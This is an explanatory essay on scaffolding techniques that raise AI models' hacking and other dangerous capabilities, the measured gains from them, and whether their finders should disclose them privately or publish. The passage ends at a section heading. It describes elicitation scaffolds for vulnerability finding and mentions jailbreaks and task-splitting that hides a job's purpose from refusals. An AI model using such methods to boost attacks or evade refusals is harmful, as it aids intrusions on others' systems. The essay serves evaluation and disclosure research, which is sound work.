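# Disclosing scaffolding techniques that raise dangerous AI capabilities

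## What is a scaffolding technique, and what choices does its finder have?

A scaffolding technique is a way of running an existing AI model that makes it better at some task without changing the model itself. It may consist of prompts, tools, code that calls the model repeatedly, or a mixture of these. Most such techniques are harmless and useful, and programmers share them openly. A few could make a widely available model much better at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers. The person who finds one may have no connection with the company that built the model, and has to decide whether to tell somebody privately before publishing. Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to do this with software flaws, but the argument about scaffolding techniques has barely started.

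### Models, scaffolds and agents

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that its maker sets during training. It needs other software to run a program, open a file or look back at what it tried an hour ago. That software, together with the instructions the model receives, is called the scaffold. A model that takes actions towards a goal inside a scaffold is called an agent.

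*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold consists of prompts (p), memory (m), tools (T), and the control logic (g) that determines what happens next. A scaffolding technique is a change to Σ that improves results while θ stays fixed. The finder therefore needs no access to the model maker's computers or training data. A paid account is enough, or a download if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can obtain its parameters and run it.

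The control logic is usually a loop. As Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues describe it in *PostTrainBench* (2026), the scaffold gives the model the text so far, finds any tool request in the reply, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and repeats. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this loop as what distinguishes an agent from a prompt alone. Many writers call the surrounding software a "harness", and some reserve that word for the code that runs the loop, using "scaffold" for the prompts and tools. But *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the two are not separate in practice, because the running code keeps rebuilding the prompts and tool lists, so one word can cover both.

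Consider a harmless case. In the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. A model that gets the puzzle directly studies the pairs and writes out an answer. It may have misread the rule, and nothing in the set-up would reveal the mistake before the answer goes in. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes how Imbue, an AI company, put the same kind of model inside a loop:

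1. The scaffold starts from a trivial program that returns the input grid unchanged.
2. It sends the model the example pairs, the current program, the program's score, and a picture of its output with the wrong cells marked. The prompt asks for a description of the rule in ordinary language, then for a better program.
3. It runs the new program on the examples, for which it has the right answers, and scores the result. Correctness on the examples makes up 90% of the score. The rest rewards simple code and a rule that seems, on a separate call to a model, to fit the new grid as well.
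4. It adds the program to a pool, picks another to improve, favouring the high scorers, and repeats for at most 16 rounds. A quarter of the time it shows the model three programs and asks for a combination.
5. It stops early if two programs score well enough, and submits the two best distinct answers, since the contest allows two.

Imbue ran the same code and prompts on three models without retraining any of them. The share of puzzles solved rose from 12.1% to 34.0% for the open-weight Kimi K2.5, at a cost of $2.67 a puzzle. It rose from 34.0% to 61.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and from 88.1% to 95.1% for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gains came from making many attempts and having a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

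Not every task offers such a check. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the puzzle contest, gives two conditions for these loops to work reliably: the model must already have enough knowledge of the subject, and the task must return a signal that software can verify. Attacks on software often meet the second condition, because the attacker soon knows whether an intrusion worked. Growing a microbe in a laboratory gives slower and less clear feedback. This is probably one reason most of the evidence on dangerous scaffolds comes from cybersecurity, and it is a reason for caution in applying that evidence to biology.

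Memory can matter as much as checking. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) covers a later set of puzzles that are small video games. The official scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long history, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

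In other cases, a new scaffold makes almost no difference. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared two scaffolds on accounting tasks, and only one model's score changed by more than chance could explain. Stronger models may also need less help. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the gap between the worst and best scaffold on a coding test was 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about four for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Yet ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the much newer Astra went from 62.7% to 99.9% on the video-game puzzles when its scaffold was changed. The only way to know what a scaffold will add seems to be to try it.

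### Dangerous capabilities and the people who test for them

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm if misused, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make biological weapons. The labs, the companies that train the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), set their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

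One way to reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity threshold, is for a "tool-augmented model" to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. Because the threshold applies to the model together with its tools, an outsider's scaffold could in principle push a released model over it without any change by the lab. Models are now close enough to the threshold for this to matter. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was then unreleased.

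Labs test their own models before release and also rely on evaluators, which are outside organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities. Some are non-profits, such as METR, and some belong to governments, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Both labs and evaluators practise elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of on a task, such as hacking. They do this because an attacker would, and a test with a clumsy scaffold would make the model look safer than it is. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques that mostly any programmer could try: better prompts, access to a command line, picking the best of several answers, an agent scaffold, and several copies of the model criticising one another. The institute cites research estimating that the gains can match those from using five to twenty times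 more computing power in training.

OpenAI's own tests have the same aim. The company uses "the best presently-available scaffolds" and a version of the model that rarely refuses, but it still regards the result as a lower bound because scaffolds keep improving. An outsider with a better scaffold than the testers had therefore knows that their estimate was too low, and the testers need to know this. An outsider may well have a better scaffold, since some testers work under tight constraints. External evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

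One reason not to post the scaffold online is that people who could never have built it could download it. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ widely in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A published scaffold partly makes up for a lack of skill at elicitation.

### Vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and scaffolding techniques

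Security disclosure practices developed around software vulnerabilities, which are defects in particular products. For example, a web server might release private files when it receives a malformed request. The server's maker didn't intend this and can usually fix it with a patch. Once customers have installed the patch, knowledge of the flaw is of little use against them.

A jailbreak is a way to get around a model's refusals. The model could already help with the harmful request, but its maker had trained it not to, and the jailbreak defeats that training. The maker can retrain the model or put a filter in front of it. These fixes are often partial, but there is a flaw to fix and the maker is in a position to try.

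A scaffolding technique can make a model more capable even when the model works as its maker intended. A lab could hardly remove the cause, because a model that no longer ran code, used tools or tried again after an error would be useless to most paying customers. The technique also tends to work on other labs' models. Imbue's loop helped models from two different makers. Poetiq, another outside group, used an openly published loop to raise Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% on the same kind of puzzle, and ARC Prize adds that Poetiq reported similar gains on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A private report to one lab may therefore leave the others exposed.

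These categories overlap. Some scaffolds split a job into small pieces, which can help the model do each piece well and can also hide the job's purpose, so that no single request looks worth refusing. The finder then has both a jailbreak and a scaffolding technique, and the lab may be able to address only the jailbreak. A working scaffold for hacking finds software vulnerabilities. The software's makers can patch them, but the scaffold remains just as effective on other products. Other gains depend on a feature of one company's service, like the settings that OpenAI changed for the video-game puzzles, and the company could restrict that feature.

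Jailbreaks can also work across many models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes that AI developers borrow flaw reports and disclosure programmes from software security, partly to coordinate the handling of flaws that transfer between models. These proposals would suit a scaffolding technique fairly well if the technique counted as a flaw, but that is doubtful when the model is doing exactly what its developer sells it to do.

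### What the finder can do

The most familiar choice is to publish everything. Imbue released its code, prompts and instructions for reproducing its result, including the exact software version, and ARC Prize's winning entries for 2025 are all open-source. Open publication lets other people check the claim and gives defenders and evaluators the method without delay. If the capability is dangerous, attackers get the method at the same time, and the finder cannot take it back.

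Publishing the result while withholding the method warns people that a model can do more than they thought, but they have to take the finder's word for it. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a set of recommendations for labs, treats sharing scaffolds as going beyond a lab's duty. It suggests that a lab that keeps its scaffold private should show how good the scaffold is by running the same model in the best open one and comparing the scores. An outsider could do the same, though others would still learn from the announcement that there is a technique to look for.

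The finder can instead report privately to the lab that makes the model. The lab can repeat its safety tests with the new scaffold, watch for customers who use the model in the same way, and tighten access. It can't do anything about its competitors' models or about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and it has a commercial interest in how serious the finding looks. An evaluator or a government body has less commercial interest in the finding and can try the scaffold on several companies' models, but it can't change those models and depends largely on the labs for access.

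Sharing in stages combines these options. The finder tells a few recipients privately, agrees with them on an embargo (a period during which they all keep quiet), and then publishes the result. The finder may also publish the method, either later or in part. Software researchers have an established version of this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. A scaffolding technique may never have a fix, so the parties need another basis for choosing when the embargo ends.

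Last, the finder can stay silent. This keeps the technique from attackers but leaves defenders without a warning, and it protects people only until somebody else has the same idea. On the ARC puzzles, others soon did. Jeremy Berman, Eric Pang and Poetiq had all published loops of this general kind by the end of 2025, and Imbue followed in February 2026. They did not work in isolation (Imbue started from Poetiq's prompts), so this is weak evidence of independent rediscovery, but it does suggest that a good scaffold seldom stays unique. ARC Prize also expects the labs to build general improvements of this sort into their products, which would give them to every customer.

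As of December 2026, no lab, evaluator or standards body appears to have published a rule telling an outsider which of these courses to take. The closest texts cover related cases. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to monitoring changes in elicitation techniques and reassessing its tests as needed, but it asks nothing of finders. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also accepts outsiders' reports of possible safety incidents through channels including support tickets and reporting forms, but a scaffold that has not yet harmed anyone hardly counts as an incident. People who find jailbreaks have somewhat more guidance. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes reward programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, open to researchers whom the company accepts and who sign a confidentiality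 agreement. For elicitation itself, the AI Security Institute has called for shared norms and for places where researchers can exchange methods responsibly, but it has not yet specified what a finder should send, to whom, or how long to wait before publishing.

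## How far can an outsider's scaffold raise a model's dangerous capabilities?

Whether a scaffold is worth reporting privately depends first on how much it improves the model. A two-point gain in a hacking score hardly justifies an embargo, but a scaffold that makes a cheap model perform like a restricted one might. Published measurements range from no gain to a twentyfold rise in score, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers compared the scaffold with.

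### Turning a better score into training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a general knowledge quiz are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They asked how much more computing power a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

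1. Take a model that its developer trained with an amount of computing power C, and measure its score p on some test.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the new technique.
3. Estimate C′, the computing power it would take to train a model that reaches p* without the technique.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) is a scaffold that lets a model write code, run it, reflect on what went wrong, and return to the most promising earlier attempt. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3.5 using LATS outscored GPT-4, which had only a few worked examples in its prompt. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-3.5 at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations and that of GPT-4 at ten times as many. By these estimates, LATS improved GPT-3.5's performance on this test more than a tenfold increase in training computation would have. LATS required no training,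 but each problem took about 80 times as much computing power to answer, because the scaffold tried five options at each of up to eight steps and called the model twice for each option.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Some of the surveyed methods adjust the model's parameters, so they aren't purely scaffolds. Any extra training a technique needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. At the time, the team estimated the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so people who could never have raised that sum could still improve what such a model did.

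The individual figures are rough. The team ran no experiments and relied on other papers, whose authors had a reason to pick tests on which their methods did well. A figure can also be high because extra training does little for that particular test. For LATS on a question-answering test, the team estimated a gain of about 400 by drawing a line through two data points, and called the estimate very uncertain. The unit also stops making sense when a bare model can't do the task at all. A model that isn't connected to a computer can't run programs, however much it is trained, and much of hacking consists of running programs. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it describes models several generations old and the team did not know whether the gains would grow or shrink with scale.

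### Two early results in hacking

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown software flaws, revisited CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests published by Meta. Meta had concluded that then-current language models were unlikely to greatly change how software is exploited. In its test, Meta gave the model the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would make the program misbehave. The model had to reply with only the answer and could not reason in writing, run the program or try again.

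Google's scaffold, Project Naptime, let the model do all of these things. It supplied a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on whether the attack had worked. Each attempt could run to 16 steps, and the model got up to 20 separate attempts. GPT-4 Turbo scored as follows:

| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 try | Meta's prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
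|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow (writing past the end of a reserved space in memory) | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Advanced memory corruption | 32% | 42% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, after Google removed an easy unintended solution | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

In the lower two rows, Google had also given Meta's prompt a more reliable way to detect crashes, which makes the comparison fairer. The rises that people usually quote, from 5% to 100% and from 24% to 76%, start from the best scores in Meta's paper, where GPT-4 Turbo itself scored 16% on the second test. The table also separates the effect of the tools from the effect of repeated tries. On buffer overflows, the tools alone made a very large difference. On memory corruption, Naptime added only four points with a single try, and the large gap appeared only when both setups got 20 tries.

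The scaffold did much less for weaker models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21% on buffer overflows with Naptime and 20 tries, compared with 19% without Naptime, apparently because the model struggled to chain the tools together. Some of these failures were easy to fix. Adding one sentence that told the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 26% to 72%. Glazunov and Brand cautioned that the tests were far from real security research because every program was small and certain to contain a bug.

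Palisade Research, a small organisation outside the labs, got a similar jump later that year. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used InterCode-CTF, a collection of 100 high-school-level hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text, the "flag". They dropped 15 exercises, mostly because these depended on websites that no longer worked. They gave the agent a fuller record of its own actions, common security tools, more turns, a planning step and up to five attempts, and had the model write out a thought before every action. The agent solved 81 of the remaining 85 exercises, or 95%.

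In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, a paper about open hacking competitions for AI, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe this as a rise from 40% to 92% in five weeks with GPT-4o. The 92% is correct for GPT-4o, since the 95% result also used a stronger model, o1-preview, for planning. But the 40% comes from GPT-4, which solved 40 of the full 100 exercises in 2023. In Palisade's own tests, GPT-4o in the basic scaffold solved 30% in one try and 50% in ten. The fairest single-model comparison is between 50% with ten tries and 92% with five, which is still a large gain.

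No single component accounts for the improvement. When Turtayev and colleagues removed components one at a time, the score fell only to 91% without the planning step, 91% without the extra tools and 90% with a third of the turns. The largest loss in these tests, ten points, came from dropping a feature that kept the model's replies in a valid format. They also worried that the models had seen some of the exercises in training. When they told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those exercises were probably easy. They concluded that some leakage was likely but that the improvement was still real.

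Neither result made a model dangerous by itself, because the targets were toy programs and school exercises. But they did show that published tests had badly underestimated existing models, and that ordinary programming was enough to reveal it. However, the starting points were very low. An agent that isn't allowed to reason or run code is a poor stand-in for what an attacker would use, especially now that ready-made coding agents do both.

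### AISLE's experiments with cheap models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic at first released it only to a group of industry partners and open-source developers, so that they could secure important systems before similar models became widely available. That head start would help much less if a good scaffold could get the same results from models already on sale.

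AISLE, a security company, set out to test this. Its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model." AISLE's business is building such systems, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took vulnerabilities from Anthropic's announcement, cut out the relevant code and showed it to small, cheap models. The main vulnerability was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, that lets an attacker take complete control of a machine running its file-sharing service. Each model saw only the faulty function and a short explanation of where its data came from, and had one attempt without tools. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that costs $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

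The models' results differed much more on a subtler flaw, which had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Only GPT-OSS-120B found the full chain of errors. Kimi K2 found most of it, and Qwen3 32B described the code as robust. Fort had included a hint about the kind of arithmetic that caused the problem.

A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20B still reported the FreeBSD flaw after the code had been fixed. Fort ran both versions through the models again and published the results:

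| Model, shown one function | Found the flaw in the vulnerable code | Recognised the patched code as safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models raised false alarms in 12 of the 18 runs on patched code. A model that always answers "vulnerable" would also score perfectly in the middle column, so for most of these models the detections are weak evidence of skill. Fort accepted the point and argued that the surrounding system matters because something has to filter out the errors.

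The second study, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*, built a simple version of that system, a scanner of about 1,700 lines of code that goes through every file in a project in three stages. First, one call to the model writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. A second call looks for flaws, using prompts that describe common memory errors. In several further rounds, the model tries to refute each finding and can search the rest of the code. The scanner never runs any code, and the model does not choose where to look, so the scanner is a scaffold without an agent. AISLE released it publicly, arguing that defenders need such tools.

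Fort first checked the scanner against known flaws. The models now received the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, in versions from before and after the fix. He added two more targets: a roughly 26-year-old memory error that the scanner had just found in FreeBSD, and a flaw that AISLE had found earlier in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

| Model, inside the scanner | FreeBSD flaw found | No false alarm about it after the patch | 26-year-old FreeBSD error found | OpenSSL flaw found |
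|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The effect of the filtering is clearest with GPT-OSS-20B. When given the function on its own, the model raised a false alarm every time. Inside the scanner, it raised no false alarms about that flaw and still found the real one in two of three runs.

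With three runs per cell, though, a difference between two and three successes could easily be chance. The targets also favour the scanner. It had already found the 26-year-old error once, and Fort chose the OpenSSL flaw because the scanner detected it more reliably than the others AISLE had on file, some of which no model found. The false-alarm column counts only alarms about the one flaw, so a model could have reported other nonexistent problems in the same file without their being counted.

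Fort then ran the scanner with GPT-5.4 nano on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has roughly 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. After ten hours, the scanner had filtered its findings down to hundreds. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, with help from coding assistants, and reported several bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and prepared a fix, and the security team was still assessing the 26-year-old error when Fort published. Model use for the whole project, including a scan of OpenBSD and all the tests above, cost less than $100, not counting staff time.

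### What the critics found

In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, commenters made three objections to AISLE's first study. They said that isolating the faulty function did the hardest part of the work in advance, that the false-alarm rate was terrible, and that the models had only described how an attack might work, whereas Mythos had built working attacks. Fort had already conceded much of this in his caveats, including that nobody had tested whether the models' proposed attacks would run.

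Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the first objection. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning products, gave five models a plain instruction to find the vulnerability in a file and ran each model eight times per file. With the whole FreeBSD file, only two of the 40 runs named the right function as their main finding, both by GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 got to the right function in seven of its eight runs, but only after settling on a wrong one. With the whole OpenBSD file, one run in 40 came close. When given just the faulty function, most models did far better, and the three from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw every time.

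Semgrep was responding to AISLE's first study, but its results also help in judging the second. AISLE reported no runs in which a model got the whole file without the scanner, so we can't tell from its results alone how much the scanner added. Comparing them with Semgrep's gives a rough estimate. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in two of eight runs with a plain prompt, and in all three runs inside AISLE's scanner. The samples are tiny, and the two companies scored differently. Semgrep required the flaw to be the main finding, while AISLE seems to have accepted any finding that survived the filter. Still, this is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of a scaffold on this flaw, and it suggests that the scaffold helped.

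A third security company got better results from public models than Semgrep did. Vidoc Security's *we reproduced anthropics mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, an encryption library, for less than $30 a file. Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD flaw, which it had missed in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. Both models only partly reproduced two other flaws.

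The objection about false alarms is harder to answer. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms reviewed 1,900 of Mythos's candidate vulnerabilities and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. AISLE gave no such rate for its scanner and left most of the surviving findings unreviewed. For someone maintaining FreeBSD, a few real bugs among hundreds of doubtful ones may not be worth the trouble. One real flaw can be enough for an attacker, who isn't harmed by the ones the scanner misses. But the attacker also has to pick out the real flaw and then turn it into a working attack, and AISLE's scanner does not do the second step.

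AISLE's work supports a fairly narrow claim. A simple, cheap scaffold got real discoveries out of weak models, some of which anyone can download, but it did not make those models as capable as Mythos.

### Do stronger models still need the help?

If models keep improving, a scaffold might matter less, because the model would work out for itself what the scaffold used to supply. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested this on machine-learning competitions, in which an agent must build a program that makes good predictions from a dataset. They kept the model, the hardware and the time limit fixed and added parts of a scaffold one by one.

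The largest gain by far came from giving the model direct access to files and a command line. The same model did much worse when it could only write out a program and see the error message if the program failed. After that, almost nothing helped. Among four ways of searching through earlier attempts, the biggest difference between any two was 2.7 percentile points, which could be chance. The best simple arrangement was one long session in which the agent decided everything for itself. On a set of 14 competitions, this agent won a medal 55.7% of the time. Encouraging it to delegate work to helper agents lowered the figure to 45.2%. Running three copies side by side gave 52.4%, and letting the three send messages to one another gave 33.3%. Only the drop to 33.3% is clearly larger than the uncertainty in the measurements.

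They also ran scaffolds that other groups had built for this kind of work. With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, the plain agent won medals in 62.5% of 30 competitions, and the best specialised scaffold did so in 47.1%. A specialised scaffold did better on average only with the weakest model, Gemma 4 31B, and even then the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. This fits the idea that an elaborate scaffold supplies abilities that stronger models already have.

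Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, reached a different result on the ARC-AGI-3 video games by comparing four versions of one agent. The first was a general agent with a command line and no advice about games. The second was the same except that it was told to stop and report when unsure, and a script then told it to continue without giving it any new information. In the third, a script also restarted lost games. The fourth was built for these games and had to keep notes by level and attempt and maintain a written account of how the game worked. None received extra facts about the rules.

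| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | With "stop and report" | With scripted restarts | Agent built for the games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The scores combine how many levels the agent finished with how few moves it needed. Between the first and last columns, the score rises by about 26 points at the weakest setting and about eight at the strongest, where only ten points were left to gain. The specialised agent closed about 35% of the gap to the maximum score at the weakest setting and about 79% at the strongest, so supplied procedures were still useful to the best model in the test.

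The kind of scaffolding each study tested probably explains some of the disagreement. Brilliantov and colleagues mostly added general machinery, such as search methods and teams of agents, which a capable agent can imitate. Rodionov added procedures for one kind of task. When he tried the general "stop and report" instruction on ordinary command-line work, results changed by at most about two points in either direction. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the specialised machine-learning scaffolds were also built for their task and still failed to beat the plain agent.

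The other difference is spending. On the video games, each higher-scoring version of Rodionov's agent also cost more to run. The specialised agent cost nearly seven times as much as the general one at the weakest setting and about 1.7 times as much at the strongest, so part of its advantage may come from extra computation. In the machine-learning study, the plain agent cost more, at about $12 a run in model fees compared with $2 for one of the specialised agents, mostly because it kept rereading its own long history. Neither study compared scaffolds at equal cost.

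An experiment that did so could settle a good deal. It would give several models, from weak to strong, the same tools and budget, and compare a plain agent, an agent with general machinery and an agent with procedures written by someone who knows the subject. To inform decisions about disclosure, it should use realistic hacking tasks rather than games or data competitions, because neither of the 2026 studies measured a dangerous capability.

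For now, outsiders probably can't repeat most of the huge gains of 2024, which came from letting models reason, use tools and try again. Any ready-made coding agent now does that. Outsiders can still add knowledge of a particular kind of task, which is likely to help weaker and cheaper models most. Many of those models are open-weight, which makes a technique harder to contain.

### Evidence outside cybersecurity

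There is much less evidence for dangerous capabilities other than hacking. Davidson and colleagues describe a chemistry agent that Boiko and colleagues built in 2023 from several copies of GPT-4. It could search the web, read equipment manuals, write code and send instructions to a liquid-handling robot. Given a short request, such as to synthesise ibuprofen, it could look up the substance, plan a procedure and write the robot's instructions. It successfully synthesised several substances. Davidson and colleagues warned that further improvements of this sort could become useful for making weapons.

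Here the scaffold gave the model an ability it lacked, because a bare model cannot operate a robot. The example doesn't show how much the scaffold improved the chemistry. To measure that, chemists or a laboratory would have to judge the plans GPT-4 wrote with the scaffold against those it wrote without it.

The same problem is harder in biology. None of the measurements above covers it, and there is no good way to convert a gain in hacking into a gain in biology. Naptime's 20 tries were useful only because it could check immediately which had worked, and a scaffold for laboratory work would need some substitute for that quick check. For this, Davidson and colleagues suggested training a second model to judge instructions for biological experiments. How much the scaffold could add would then depend on how often that model's judgments were correct.

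## Why have some researchers withheld agent methods while others published them?

Groups that build agents for risky tasks have been deciding whether to publish their methods since at least 2023. That year ARC Evals, a small non-profit team, redacted a report even though its staff thought publishing more would probably reduce risk. In 2026 AISLE gave away its scanner because it thought hiding such tools would leave software less safe. Both groups explained their reasons, and enough time has passed to check some of the predictions behind ARC Evals' decision.

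### The ARC Evals redactions

In August 2023 ARC Evals, now METR, published an early test of AI agents' autonomy. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) examined whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to unfamiliar problems. It tested agents based on models such as GPT-4 on 12 tasks, from looking something up on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign.

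ARC Evals needed capable agents for a fair test, but a full account of those agents would have helped other people build their own. It therefore withheld the complete transcripts of the agents' runs and its more detailed notes on what the agents did well and badly. Researchers working on safety evaluations could ask for more, and the team planned to share some of the material with AI labs and policymakers. It might publish the rest later if the risk was clearly minimal or a fuller analysis justified it.

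The staff redacted the report even though their best guess was that a more complete version would reduce risk overall and do little to advance dangerous capabilities. They also guessed that most stakeholders would approve of publishing it. But they had asked several people to check a draft for such risks, and some had significant concerns. Since there was no consensus and little public debate, and their own analysis was at an early stage, they decided to "err on the side of caution for the time being."

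ARC Evals had some reason to worry about imitation. Auto-GPT, a program that became very popular in the spring of 2023, let GPT-4 pursue a goal over many steps. Its developer, Toran Bruce Richards, told ARC Evals in writing that a description of the team's earlier tests had inspired him. He had seen it in the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's capabilities and risks. That exchange is the only evidence of the influence. ARC Evals also thought that something like Auto-GPT would soon have appeared anyway, because other programmers had already developed LangChain, a library for building agents, without knowing of ARC Evals' work. Still, Richards apparently needed only a description to get started, so keeping a method private may not prevent imitation once the result is announced.

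The redactions did not delay one programmer for long either. Broadley (2023), in *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*, described an agent he built within about a month of the report. It ran on his laptop, used GPT-4, and could execute commands and click through web pages. He spent two or three hours improving the prompt. The agent completed every task ARC Evals' agents had completed and also created a Bitcoin wallet, which theirs had not. It did worse on one task, setting up another language model on a server. The two set-ups weren't identical, and Broadley approved each command before it ran.

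Broadley then faced the same decision about his own agent. He hesitated to release the code because he did not want to accidentally advance the field, although he thought any programmer could easily reproduce it. One reader suggested publishing the tests but not the agent, so that labs could check their own models without anyone getting a better agent. Another thought one more agent would attract little attention because so many start-ups were already promoting them. Broadley eventually released the agent as part of METR's public tools.

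### What METR publishes now

METR has since become much more open about its agents. Its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) says that "our agents are public". Its public *Autonomy Evals Guide* provides test tasks, software for running them, and advice on getting the best performance out of a model. The advice is close to what ARC Evals withheld in 2023, since it explains how to spot an agent's failures and fix the easy ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides results for public models, along with the analysis code and raw data, but some of the tasks remain private.

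Most of the secrecy now protects the companies whose models METR tests. When a lab provides an unreleased model, METR's staff give it a codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the people working on that evaluation can see what the model writes. They also make a secret copy of the agent code for each evaluation, so any adjustments for an unreleased model stay private at first. METR also redacted its report on GPT-5. Sato, who also worked on the 2023 report, said the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. These omissions did not affect METR's conclusions.

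METR's documents do not describe the change as a reversal of the 2023 decision. The most likely reason for it is that general-purpose agents became ordinary products, so withholding one would protect nobody. METR's openness is therefore only a weak precedent for publishing a scaffold that is unusually good at hacking.

### Christiano's argument for sharing

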